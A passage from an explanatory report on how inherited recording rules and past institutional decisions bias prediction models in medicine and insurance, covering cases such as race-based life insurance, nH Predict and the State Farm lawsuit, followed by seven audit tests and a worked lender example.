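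The older lung equations fail this test more clearly than the kidney equations. They defined "healthy" separately for each race, so if poverty, pollution or dangerous work had damaged the lungs of many Black people in the reference data, the equations treated some of that damage as normal. They accurately showed whether a patient's result was typical of the group, but a disability assessor needs to know whether the patient's lungs are impaired.

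Researchers can check both versions of the kidney formula against a more demanding test that measures true kidney function. Lesley Inker and colleagues found that the 2021 formula gave results about 4 units too low for Black patients and about 4 units too high for others. By this measure, the race term had captured a real average difference in the study data. Its defenders can fairly point out that removing it makes the estimate less accurate for some Black patients, which can matter when a doctor chooses a drug dose. Opponents reply that race is a crude substitute for whatever causes the difference, and that the adjustment delays diagnosis for Black patients whose creatinine doesn't fit the average.

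A better measurement avoids much of this dispute. Cystatin C, another blood marker of kidney function, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Pharmacy Times (2026) notes that international guidelines from 2024 reject race in eGFR equations, and describes formulas that combine creatinine with cystatin C as promising when doctors need more precision. Similarly, a hospital that recorded family histories properly would have less need to adjust for race in a cancer model.

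Until such data exist, the choice has to be made separately for each model. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model. The decision also depends on accurate records of race. An adjustment that works with self-reported race, as in the cancer study, could fail with Medicare's less reliable race codes.

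## Evidence from insurance investigations and lawsuits

Hospitals and credit bureaus have let outside researchers test models on real records. Insurers rarely do, so most of what outsiders know comes from regulators, court files, journalists and *rate filings*, the documents in which an insurer explains its prices to a state regulator.

This evidence varies in strength. Regulators and courts weigh the evidence before making a finding. A settlement shows only that a company agreed to pay, often without admitting fault. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a judge who refuses to dismiss it has decided only that the allegations, if true, would amount to a plausible claim. Internal documents reveal what managers planned or believed, but investigators choose which ones to publish. A rate filing gives the pricing formula without showing whether the prices match the risk. None of these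 sources normally includes a model's training data, so they can show that an old rule survived in an insurer's files much more easily than they can show that a model learned it.

### Life policies priced by race

For much of the twentieth century, American insurers sold small life policies, known as industrial life or burial insurance, that paid for little more than a funeral. Many companies charged Black customers more than White customers for the same coverage, or gave them less coverage for the same premium. They justified this by citing differences in average death rates.

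Claims Journal (2011) describes policies that the insurer Texas Imperial took over from other companies. Race-based pricing of new policies had stopped by 1960, but nobody ever adjusted the death benefits on many older policies, or the cash customers received for giving one up early. The Texas settlement covered policies still in force after 1995, at least 35 years after the practice officially ended.

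The old prices lasted because a life insurance contract fixes the premium and the benefit on the day of sale. When a company changes its price list, only new customers pay the new prices, and the billing system keeps collecting the old amounts from everyone else. In June 2000 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state regulators, adopted a resolution stating that in many instances companies had never corrected the original discrimination and were still collecting different premiums by race (Insurance Journal, *NAIC Adopts Resolution on Race Criteria, Small Face Value Products*, 2000).

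Takeovers made the origin of these prices harder to see. Claims Journal (2007) reports a settlement with Americo over policies issued between 1928 and 1960 by companies that Americo later bought. According to California's insurance department, those companies had also assigned risk classes by race. A buyer receives such a class as a code in a policy file, and may have no staff who remember how the seller assigned it.

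Insurance Journal's *N.C. Settlement to Benefit 25,000 Minority-Members* (2006) reports that Western and Southern Life, which had acquired eight companies that sold such policies, ran an internal programme in 1988, and again in 2000 and 2001, to identify the affected policies. The second search suggests that the first had not resolved the problem.

The evidence that insurers charged race-based premiums is unusually good. ThinkAdvisor's *NY Life to Refund Race Based Payments* (2004) reports that New York Life acknowledged charging Black customers more for certain policies sold between 1920 and 1948 and agreed to refund up to $10 million. American General's settlement provided $206 million in refunds and other relief for millions of customers or their heirs, according to Insurance Journal's *States Ratify $213.5 Million Settlement on Discriminatory* (2000). In 2002, the South Carolina Administrative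 Law Court held that Liberty Life had broken state law by using race-based premiums.

Not every court found the practice illegal. *Race Based Underwriting and the Death of Burial Insurance* (McGlamery, 2009) discusses a 2005 case in which a court found no rule against a life insurer using race to assess customers.

The billing systems used no learned model and collected what the contracts specified. But a model trained on the same files could have learned the old racial distinction. If an insurer in 2000 had trained one to predict which customers would stop paying, it would have rated customers with poor-value policies as unreliable if they had given up more often, as they might well have. The model would not have needed a field for race, because the code for the type of policy would have carried the same information.

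### Territory codes and old prices

Car and home insurers split each state into territories and store a territory code in every policy file. To set prices, an insurer divides the average cost of claims in a territory by the average for the whole state. This ratio is called a *relativity*, and a relativity of 1.40 adds 40% to the price.

A territory with few claims gives an unreliable ratio. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, therefore blend it with a second figure:

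new relativity = Z × ratio from recent claims + (1 − Z) × fallback

Z is the *credibility* of the recent claims. One traditional rule sets it at √(number of claims / 1,082), capped at 1. The fallback may be the average of neighbouring territories, the state average or the relativity already in use.

If the fallback is the current relativity, an old price becomes part of the new one. Suppose that decades ago an insurer set a territory's relativity at 1.40, for reasons nobody now remembers, and that claims there now match the state average. With 271 new claims at each review, Z is about 0.5. The relativity falls to 1.20 at the first review, 1.10 at the second and 1.05 at the third. After three reviews, customers still pay 5% extra even though their recent claims are no higher than average.

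Without this caution, a few bad accidents could double the price in a small town. In a territory with many claims, Z reaches 1 and the old price drops out of the calculation at the first review, so old assumptions last longest where there are few claims to contradict them. Insurers' past decisions can cause this shortage of claims. NAIC's *Race and Insurance* notes that regulators took up *redlining*, the practice of refusing or restricting cover in certain neighbourhoods, in the 1960s and 1970s. A company that once avoided a neighbourhood has few past claims from it. Its data also leave out people who later went without cover because the price was too high, which is another case of selective labels.

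In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports tested whether car insurance premiums matched risk across neighbourhoods in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. They compared quotes for the same hypothetical safe driver in different postal areas with the average amount insurers had paid out per car in each area. Some insurers charged as much as 30% more in areas with mostly minority residents than in whiter areas with similar payouts. In Illinois, 33 of the 34 companies studied charged at least 10% more.

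Insurers replied that they don't collect customers' race and that they price by risk. They also objected that the payouts were averages across all companies, which may not match any single company's losses. That objection is serious for the figures on individual insurers, but less convincing as an explanation for Illinois, where almost every company's prices differed in the same direction. The blending formula could produce this pattern if the old relativities were too high in minority areas, but so could several other pricing choices, and the study could not distinguish among them.

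### Credit files in a second industry

Many American car and home insurers also use a *credit-based insurance score*, which a statistical model calculates from a person's credit file. Unlike a lender's score, it predicts the cost of future insurance claims. But it still depends on what the credit bureaus' reporting rules include in the file or leave out, so a phone bill that went to a debt collector can raise the price of car insurance. Scoring is also a problem for people with little credit history, and many states require insurers to treat a missing history as neutral unless they can justify doing otherwise.

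The Federal Trade Commission published the main official test of credit-based insurance scores in 2007, using car insurance policies from five companies. The scores predicted claims, including among customers of the same race. Adding the score to a pricing model raised the average predicted cost by 10% for Black customers and by 4.2% for Hispanic customers, and lowered it by 1.6% for White customers.

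The FTC's economists then tested whether the score was merely a proxy for race by adding race to the model, so that the score could no longer stand in for it. The score still raised predicted costs by 8.9% for Black customers and 3.5% for Hispanic customers. On this evidence, most of the effect came from a real link between credit history and claims, and only a small part from the score acting as a proxy for race. One commissioner dissented, partly because the insurers had supplied the data voluntarily.

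The FTC could not establish why credit history predicts claims. People with little money may report small losses that richer people pay for themselves. If so, the score partly measures who files claims, not only who has accidents. This doesn't matter to an insurer estimating its costs, because it wants to predict paid claims, but it would matter to an employer or a court that took the score as a measure of careful driving.

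Pandemic relief led lenders to report paused loans as current, which changed the credit files used to calculate insurance scores. In 2021 Washington State's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, temporarily banned credit-based pricing, arguing that the relief had made credit histories unreliable. Insurers' trade groups sued, and in 2022 a state judge ruled that Kreidler had exceeded his authority. The case was about his legal powers, so it didn't settle how much accuracy the scores had lost.

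### Flood insurance and missing elevations

The height of a building's lowest floor strongly affects its flood risk, yet for decades the US government's flood insurance programme lacked this measurement for many of the buildings it covered. Congress created the programme in 1968 and allowed discounted premiums for buildings older than their community's first flood-risk map. The discounted price did not depend on elevation, so the owners had no need to pay a surveyor to measure it. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lacked the elevation data needed to calculate the full risk of these properties.

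An empty elevation field therefore usually meant that the building was old and its insurance was subsidised. The elevations recorded for old buildings were also not typical, because an owner could choose the full-risk price if a survey showed that it was lower than the discounted one. Suppose a town has 100 old buildings, half of them one metre above the expected flood level and half one metre below. If only 20 owners, all on higher ground, submit surveys, every recorded elevation will be one metre above the flood level. An analyst who filled the 80 gaps with the average recorded value would place all 100 buildings above the flood level, although 50 are below it.

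In October 2021 FEMA began introducing a new pricing system that estimates every building's elevation from other data. This largely solves the problem of the missing elevation field, but old discounts still affect premiums. The law limits premium increases to 18% a year for most customers, so someone who started with a large discount may need many years to reach the full price. Until then, the recorded premium reflects both the risk and the old subsidy. A model trained to treat premiums as a measure of flood risk would learn that old houses are safer than they are, though there is no public evidence that anyone has trained one this way.

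### Models that learn from an insurer's decisions

Health insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. Each request leaves a record of the patient's condition and the insurer's decision. A model trained on these records predicts what the insurer would decide, not whether the patient needs the treatment. If reviewers were too strict with one type of care, the model will be too, and a test on held-out decisions will count its refusals as correct.

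*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the closest look at such models. It draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. All three sell Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the government's Medicare coverage. The investigation concerned *post-acute care*, the nursing and rehabilitation patients receive after leaving hospital.

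CVS built and tested a predictive model to "Maximize Approvals" for hospital and other inpatient admissions. The company concluded that the model threatened profits by approving too many requests that CVS thought should be denied. Its documents called these approvals mistakes, so the standard for a mistake was the company's own view of what to deny. The documents put the rate of these mistakes ten times higher for post-acute care than for ordinary hospital admissions. Another CVS programme advised concentrating on requests with "a significant probability to be denied". The obvious way to estimate that probability is from reviewers' decisions on earlier requests.

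In early 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a different model that had sped up reviews and increased denials in tests. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. This could be true, since a program can check a long file more thoroughly than a hurried nurse. But it is true only if the new decisions were right, and comparing them with the old ones cannot show that.

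In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group also discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. Such a model would learn partly which patients need care and partly which patients have a persistent relative or a lawyer to help them appeal.

UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of prior authorisation requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was introducing several kinds of automation during those years, but the timing alone does not show that automation caused the increase. The Senate staff called the figures troubling whether predictive technology or human judgement produced them.

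### nH Predict and past lengths of stay

The best-known disputed model in health insurance is nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated it in 2023, in articles reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The tool uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. It then estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing home and sets a target discharge date.

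A past stay is a doubtful label for how much care somebody needs, because it also depends on who was paying. Suppose ten similar patients each needed 30 days, but an insurer stopped paying for six of them after 20 days and they went home. The average recorded stay is

(6 × 20 + 4 × 30) / 10 = 24 days

A model trained on these records would predict 24 days for a patient who needs 30.

The tool's predictions could also be too long if most of its records came from 20-day stays. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth after running the federal Medicare agency, complained that nursing homes had kept many patients for 20 days because Medicare's rules allowed it. Traditional Medicare charges patients nothing for the first 20 days and a daily fee after that, so a stay of exactly 20 days may reflect the fee as much as the patient's recovery. NaviHealth has not published any study of how accurate the tool's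 predictions are.

In one case Ross and Herman describe, the tool estimated that Frances Walter, aged 85, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified, and two days later her insurer, Security Health Plan, refused to keep paying. Payment stopped on the 17th day, when Walter could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of care. Together, the ruling and the records show that the prediction was used to argue for a wrongful denial, but they do not show why the prediction was too short.

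The tool may also have influenced the data that a later version could learn from. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry writes that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. If staff met that target, nearly every prediction would look accurate. A model retrained on those stays would learn its own earlier estimates, much as a low credit score can help cause the default it predicts.

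### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In November 2023 the families of Gene Lokken and other patients sued UnitedHealth Group, alleging that it had used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. The company denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that the tool estimates a patient's needs "based on past experience" so that staff can plan the patient's discharge. It also states that only doctors deny coverage, and that they do so without relying on the tool.

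In the memorandum, the company acknowledges one link to coverage. NaviHealth's care coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs nursing-home care. A coordinator can't deny care but can refer the patient to a doctor who can. Even by the company's account, a short prediction could therefore mean that a patient risks losing coverage sooner, though the coordinator ultimately chooses the review date.

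The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on a sentence in the insurance documents that promised clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. The court assumed the families' allegations were true for that ruling and did not decide whether they were.

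The families allege that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and social media posts have turned this into a "90% error rate". According to Potter, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, 18 of them successful, and the other 9,980 denials would go untested. If every successful appeal corrected an error and every failed one confirmed a correct decision, the true error rate could be from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with the strongest cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials is likely to be below 90%.

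The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more informative. Potter reports that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. On the same assumption, at least 9.6% of all denials were wrong. The figures cover denials by many insurers, with or without a predictive tool.

On 9 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. But the court also ruled in its *Order* (2026) that the company need not produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind the tool, because they were not relevant to a contract dispute. The families could therefore win without anyone outside the company finding out whether nH Predict learned the payment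 habits of earlier insurers.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group again denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

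Humana, which also used naviHealth's services, faces a similar lawsuit. A lawsuit against Cigna concerns PxDx, a system that allegedly let doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. PxDx compares the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses that justify it, so it applies a written rule rather than one learned by a model.

### State Farm's claims screening

Insurers also use models to decide which claims to check for fraud. The labels used to train these models usually come from past investigations, so they miss fraud in claims that nobody investigated. Suppose two neighbourhoods each produce 1,000 claims, 50 of them fraudulent. Adjusters investigate 30% of the claims from the first neighbourhood and 10% from the second, choosing them at random, and catch every fraud they examine. They record 15 frauds in the first and 5 in the second. If the developer treats every other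 claim as honest, the model learns that fraud is three times as common in the first neighbourhood. When the insurer then sends more investigators there, they find more fraud, which seems to confirm the pattern.

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in 2022 over how it handles claims. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2022) uses a survey of about 800 Black and White homeowners to argue that the company treats the two groups differently. Her lawyers blame the alleged difference on algorithms that screen claims. State Farm replied that it treats all customers fairly and pays what it owes promptly, according to Courthouse News Service.

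A survey can show that one group had a harder time getting paid, but not that a model caused it. Adjusters, local offices or different kinds of damage could produce the same gap. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reports that in September 2023 a judge dismissed some of the claims but found the alleged connection plausible enough for the case to continue. The judge did not find that State Farm had discriminated.

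The case has moved slowly since. *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (Haska and Younas, 2023), a case summary updated in 2026, reports that in January 2025 the court refused the plaintiffs' request to force State Farm to disclose more evidence. The two sides were still exchanging evidence on 19 February 2026. *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination* (Romero, 2025) describes a separate lawsuit in Alabama, which alleges that State Farm used discriminatory algorithms against elderly and disabled Black homeowners.

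### How directly the cases show a model learning an old rule

Only four of these cases involve a model that developers trained, or allegedly trained, on past records. They appear here in order of how directly the evidence connects the model to an earlier rule or practice:

| Case | Earlier rule or practice | Evidence that the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| CVS's approval models | The insurer's own standard for refusing care | Internal documents judged predictions against that standard |
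| Credit-based insurance scores | Credit bureaus' reporting rules | The scores use the files directly, but nobody has isolated the effect of a reporting rule |
| nH Predict | How long earlier patients stayed, and who paid | The tool relies on past stays, but its data are secret |
| State Farm's claims screening | Past decisions about which claims to investigate | Allegations and a survey of customers |

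CVS comes first because its documents show what the company counted as a wrong answer, though they do not prove that a model in daily use learned to refuse care that patients needed. The cases are not ordered by the strength of the evidence for harm. The FTC's test of credit-based scores is much more rigorous than anything public about CVS, but it examined whether the scores predict claims and act as a proxy for race.

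The life insurance cases contain the best proof that an old rule survived, but they don't belong in the ranking because no model learned from the policies. Territory relativities and flood premiums don't belong in it either, because an actuary's formula or a law kept the old price in place, and anyone who reads the formula or the law can see how. For nH Predict, the missing evidence is a breakdown of its 6 million past patients by who paid for their care and why each stay ended.

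## Tests for auditing inherited data

Held-out records follow the same recording rule as the training records, so an auditor needs evidence from outside both. This can be an old form, a total from another department, the date of a rule change, a second outcome, or a person who knows how staff did the work. Seven tests use these sources. The first two need no model and take little effort, and they provide the dates and suspected problems that later tests depend on.

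### A history of every field

The auditor starts with the list of fields the model uses, including the label, and collects the old forms, manuals and software release notes that describe them. For each field, the auditor records who fills it in, when and why, which values the form allows, what a blank means, and when any of these changed. People who used the old system can often fill gaps in the paperwork.

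A field is suspect if staff recorded it for a purpose that conflicts with the model's, or if its meaning changed during the training period. In the pneumonia study, a field history would have revealed the footnote explaining that a zero could mean either "normal" or "not mentioned". But a field history doesn't measure how much a rule affects predictions, and it can miss habits that nobody wrote down or remembers.

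Several new tools use language models to document old databases. In *DBAutoDoc*, Nagarajan and Altman (2026) describe one they built, which infers how tables connect and writes a description of every table and column for about $0.70 per 100 tables. They report an overall score of 96.1% on a sample company database with 71 tables. However, 65% of the score depends on finding *keys*, the columns that identify rows and link tables. The other 35% depends on how many tables and columns received a description with a confidence rating of at least 0.5, whether or not the description was correct.

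*Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (Helwig, 2026) compared machine-written column descriptions with human-written ones. Helwig removed the column names from 11 public databases, so a language model had to infer each column's meaning from its values. The model alone described 94% of the columns and recovered on average 22% of the meaningful words in their full names. Helwig's system, Rosetta, first looks for patterns in the values and can decline to answer. It described only 42% of the columns but recovered 48% of the words, although with so few databases the margin of error on this difference just included zero.

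On the 283 columns that both methods described, Rosetta's descriptions were no better than the other method's, and they were slightly worse on two of three measures. Rosetta's advantage came from leaving difficult columns blank. This is still useful to an auditor, who can ask someone who knows the database about those columns. But how often Rosetta left columns blank depended on the underlying language model, and with a different model it described 82% of them. Helwig then added a rule in the software that blocks descriptions without supporting evidence.

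Better descriptions may also bring only small practical gains. In *Automatic database description generation for Text-to-SQL* (2025), machine-written descriptions raised one language model's accuracy on database questions from 37.8% to 39.4%. No tool can determine from the values alone why a clerk filled in a field or what a manager told the clerk to leave out.

### Code tables and plausible totals

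For the second test, the auditor needs the code table, a count of each code by year, and a total from an independent source, such as published accounts or a census. The auditor translates the codes, adds up the counts and compares the results with the independent total. Warning signs include an implausible share, a code that is missing from the table, and a count that suddenly doubles. The German Credit code table would have failed this test because it labelled 963 of 1,000 borrowers as foreign workers.

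The test can miss two swapped codes if the groups are about the same size. It can also miss a merged code, because the category's total can be correct even though it mixes very different people.

Language models can decode some values well. On a clinical database, Rosetta correctly decoded 95.5% of 134 diagnosis codes from the ninth revision of the ICD and left the drug codes blank. The ICD is public, so a language model has probably seen it in training, whereas a lender's private status codes may appear nowhere outside the company. On the 11 public databases, where most codes were specific to one database, Rosetta recovered only 29% of the wording in the human-written code tables. Even when codes come from a public catalogue, an auditor has to confirm which edition applies.

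Software can verify a few kinds of data by arithmetic. The last digit of a bank card number, its check digit, is calculated from the others, so software can check whether a column really holds card numbers. Helwig built six columns containing different kinds of valid identifiers and six that looked the same but had wrong check digits. Rosetta confirmed all six valid columns and none of the others. The check proves only what kind of number a column holds, so a valid card number could still belong to the customer, a guarantor or a previous owner of the account.

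### Training before a change and testing after it

Once the auditor has a list of dates on which rules changed, they can check each one by training a model on records from before the date and testing it on records from after it. They then do the same for a date on which nothing is known to have changed. If performance falls much further for the rule-change date, the rule change is a likely cause.

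An auditor can strengthen the evidence by recomputing the newer records under the old limits, as researchers did when they cut longer Medicare claims back to nine diagnoses. If performance recovers, the drop probably came mostly from a change in how staff recorded people rather than in the people themselves. The auditor should check the average prediction as well as the AUROC, because a new rule can make every prediction too high without changing the ranking.

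Blank fields need the same treatment. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from catheters, warns that a change in policy or clinical practice can alter what a missing value indicates. A model's warnings can also change which tests doctors order, and therefore which values are missing.

This test can't detect a rule that stayed the same throughout the data. A hospital that has always used cost as a stand-in for illness has no earlier period to compare with. The result is also unclear if something else changed at the same time as the rule.

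### A model that sees only blanks and times

The fourth test measures how much of a model's accuracy could come from the institution's own activity. The auditor replaces every value with a marker for whether the field has an entry, adds the time of each entry, and trains a new model on nothing else. Both models must use the same people and the same label. A useful comparison is

share of improvement = (AUROC with markers only − 0.5) / (AUROC of full model − 0.5)

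A share near 1 means that blanks and times alone predict almost as well as the full record. It doesn't prove that the full model relies on them, because a test result and the decision to order the test can carry the same information. So the auditor also retrains the model without the times and the markers for blanks, and measures how much accuracy drops.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, ran a large trial of a similar idea. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals and gave their model only patient and provider details and the items that each hospital charged for on the first day. The model could see that a doctor had ordered a blood test but never saw the result. They compared it with published models that used full medical records:

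| Outcome | AUROC, charges only | AUROC, full records | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 78% |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 | 89% |

The shares are only a rough guide, because the full-record models came from two other hospitals with different patients. The charges also show which drugs and procedures patients received, so they contain more information than a marker for a blank field would. Still, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues reasonably conclude that a model must beat such a benchmark before anyone can claim it gives doctors new information. They describe a patient whose doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition. The result comes back normal and the doctor stops worrying, but a model that relies on the test having been ordered still rates the patient as high-risk.

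Not every dataset shows this pattern. In the study of catheter infections, three ways of handling missing data performed about equally well with or without markers for blanks.

Removing the markers can also make a model less accurate. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) proves that even perfectly filling in every missing value can lower the best accuracy a model could reach, because it erases the information in the blank. The paper proposes a separate marker for each reason a value is missing, so that a test nobody ordered is marked differently from a lost result. This requires a record of the reasons, which is another use for the field history.

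### Calibration against a second outcome

To check a model against the quantity that matters, an auditor needs to know each person's group and a second outcome that depends less on the suspect rule. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses diabetes as an example. A label based only on a doctor's diagnosis misses more cases among people who seldom see a doctor, so the paper compares the predictions with a label that also uses blood test results. The predictions were miscalibrated by race and ethnicity even though the model's inputs included each patient's group.

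The auditor converts the model's scores into predictions of the second outcome, sorts people into cells of similar cases, and calculates for each cell

gap = (average prediction − average outcome in group A) − (average prediction − average outcome in group B)

A negative gap means that the model underestimates group A more than group B.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this test to the care-management score that predicted cost. They used the artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released, and converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. They formed the cells from one part of the data and tested them on another, so a chance pattern in the first part could not count as evidence.

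The score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the actual 1.36, because its errors in different cells cancelled out. It predicted 0.78 too few conditions per patient in the sickest cell, which contained a third of the records, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many in the four healthier cells.

The score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. This gap had two sources. First, Black patients were more often in the sickest cell (49% of their records, compared with 33% for White patients), where the score was too low for everyone. Second, within that cell, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Raising the score for all very sick patients would address only the first problem. When Modenesi and colleagues trained a model on illness instead of cost, they detected no gap within any cell.

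Small groups limit this test. Modenesi and colleagues compared groups only if each had at least 100 records in the cell and, for yes-or-no outcomes, at least ten expected events and ten expected non-events. In a separate study of intensive-care patients from 147 hospitals, they could not compare Hispanic and White patients because most Hispanic patients came from about four hospitals. The test also fails if the second outcome has the same bias as the first, for example when both depend on how often a person sees a doctor.

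### Fresh labels for a random sample

If no second outcome exists, the auditor can create one for a few hundred people. Experts read each person's original file and decide what the label should have been, without seeing the recorded label or the model's prediction. Ideally, two experts read each file and a third settles disagreements. The share of labels they change estimates the error rate, with a 95% margin of error of about

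1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share changed and n is the number of files. If experts change 20% of 400 labels, the margin is 3.9 points, so the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%. Halving the margin takes four times as many files.

Comparing groups takes many more files than auditors may expect. If the 400 files cover two groups of 200, the margin is about 5.5 points for each group and 7.8 points for the difference between them. An audit could easily miss a real difference of five points. A group that makes up 5% of the sample has only 20 files and a margin of about 18 points. An auditor who cares about small groups should draw extra files from them and adjust for the extra files when calculating the overall rate.

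The sample must also include records that the label did not flag. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined job adverts that a language model had labelled as remote or not, to study the link between remote work and pay. About 95% of the "remote" labels were right, but the estimated link was nearly 40% too weak because the model had missed other remote jobs. The paper recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged records across the full range of how likely a record was to be flagged. The person checking the adverts does not see the pay, since it might make them more inclined to call a well-paid job remote. In one of the paper's audits, checking the first 350 adverts was enough to settle the question.

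Careless relabelling can make an audit show a problem that doesn't exist. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, tested speech recognition in India using transcripts from the kind of workers AI companies usually hire. The software appeared to perform differently for urban and rural speakers, but the difference disappeared after an expensive correction of the transcripts.

Auditors can also use statistical methods to look for suspicious labels without collecting new ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this on medical images and found that it worked for moderate bias, but less well when errors were so common that they resembled the normal pattern. The paper treats the results as signs of possible bias, which a small set of clean labels can confirm.

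Experts can correct only what they can see in the file. For example, an expert who rereads the chart of an asthmatic patient who survived pneumonia will confirm that the patient survived.

### Expert review of the learned rules

The last test needs a readable model, such as the one that adds up a separate curve for each characteristic. If the model in use isn't readable, the auditor can train a readable one on the same data. Experts look at each curve and mark anything that contradicts what they know, as well as any jump at a suspiciously round number. The auditor then looks in the field history for a cause.

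*Neural Additive Models* (2020) gives two examples from intensive care. The predicted risk of death dropped suddenly where a measure of blood oxygen was 332, because most patients had never had this measurement and somebody had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The risk curve for blood pressure also jumped at 175, 200 and 225. The paper suggests that doctors begin stronger treatments at these levels, so patients just above each one do better than patients just below it. Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed either pattern.

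This test depends heavily on the reviewers. They may accept a wrong pattern because it sounds sensible, or invent a convincing explanation for a meaningless one. If two fields overlap, the model can split an effect between their curves, so each looks harmless. A readable substitute may also have learned different rules from the model in use.

### A worked audit

Suppose a lender made 25,000 car loans before January 2019 and 25,000 afterwards. Its model predicts which loans will receive status code 7, which the current code table defines as "90 days late".

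*Field history.* A retired collections manager explains that, before 2019, staff also used code 7 for payment plans that let people with seasonal jobs pay less in winter and catch up in summer. New software then gave the plans their own code, 8. The manager adds that loan officers phoned an applicant's employer only when they had doubts, so the call-date field is filled in mostly for doubtful applications.

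*Totals.* Before 2019, 2,000 loans had code 7, but the finance department's accounts show that only 1,600 loans from that period were ever 90 days late, which leaves 400 to explain. After 2019, 1,600 loans had code 7 and 400 had code 8.

To check the effect of a rule change, the auditor trains a model on loans from before the change date and tests it on the newer loans. The model predicts 2,000 code 7s among the newer loans, but there are only 1,600, and its AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.72. When the auditor counts codes 7 and 8 together, as the old rule did, the total is 2,000 and the AUROC returns to 0.76, so the drop in code 7s came from the new rule rather than from safer borrowers.

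*Blanks and times.* A model given only which fields have entries, and when staff made them, has an AUROC of 0.66, achieving 62% of the full model's improvement over guessing. Removing the date of the employer call lowers the full model's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.75. The lender plans to phone every employer from next year, which will make the field uninformative, so the auditor recommends removing it.

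The auditor checks the model against a second outcome, using a credit bureau's record of who fell 90 days behind on any other debt within two years. The predictions are first rescaled to match the average rate in that record. Among 2,000 seasonal workers with a predicted risk of about 10%, 6% fell behind, compared with 11% of 2,000 other borrowers with the same prediction. The margins of error are just over one point, so the model clearly overestimates seasonal workers' risk.

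*Fresh labels.* Two loan officers read the payment ledgers of 400 random older loans with code 7, without seeing the code or the model's score. They find that 80 were never 90 days late. This error rate of 20%, plus or minus about four points, implies that between 320 and 480 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, which fits the 400 that the accounts left unexplained. They also read 400 ledgers from the 23,000 older loans without code 7 and find no missed cases. When a sample contains no missed cases, the upper limit on their rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Here that is 0.75%, so up to about 170 late loans could still lack code 7.

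In an expert review, a branch manager examines a readable version of the model, in which risk rises sharply for people who work in farming and tourism. The manager recognises them as the customers who used winter payment plans.

The lender uses its ledgers to correct all 2,000 old labels, removes the employer field and retrains the model. The difference between seasonal workers and other borrowers at the same predicted risk shrinks from five points to one. The new model could still be wrong about applicants the lender rejected, because they have no ledger. The credit bureau may have records of how they paid their other debts.

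### Which tests suit which problem

A recording rule can enter a model by five routes, and no single test covers them all:

| Route | Most useful tests | Sign of a problem | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy label | Field history, second outcome, fresh labels | People with the same score have different second outcomes by group | The second outcome has the same bias |
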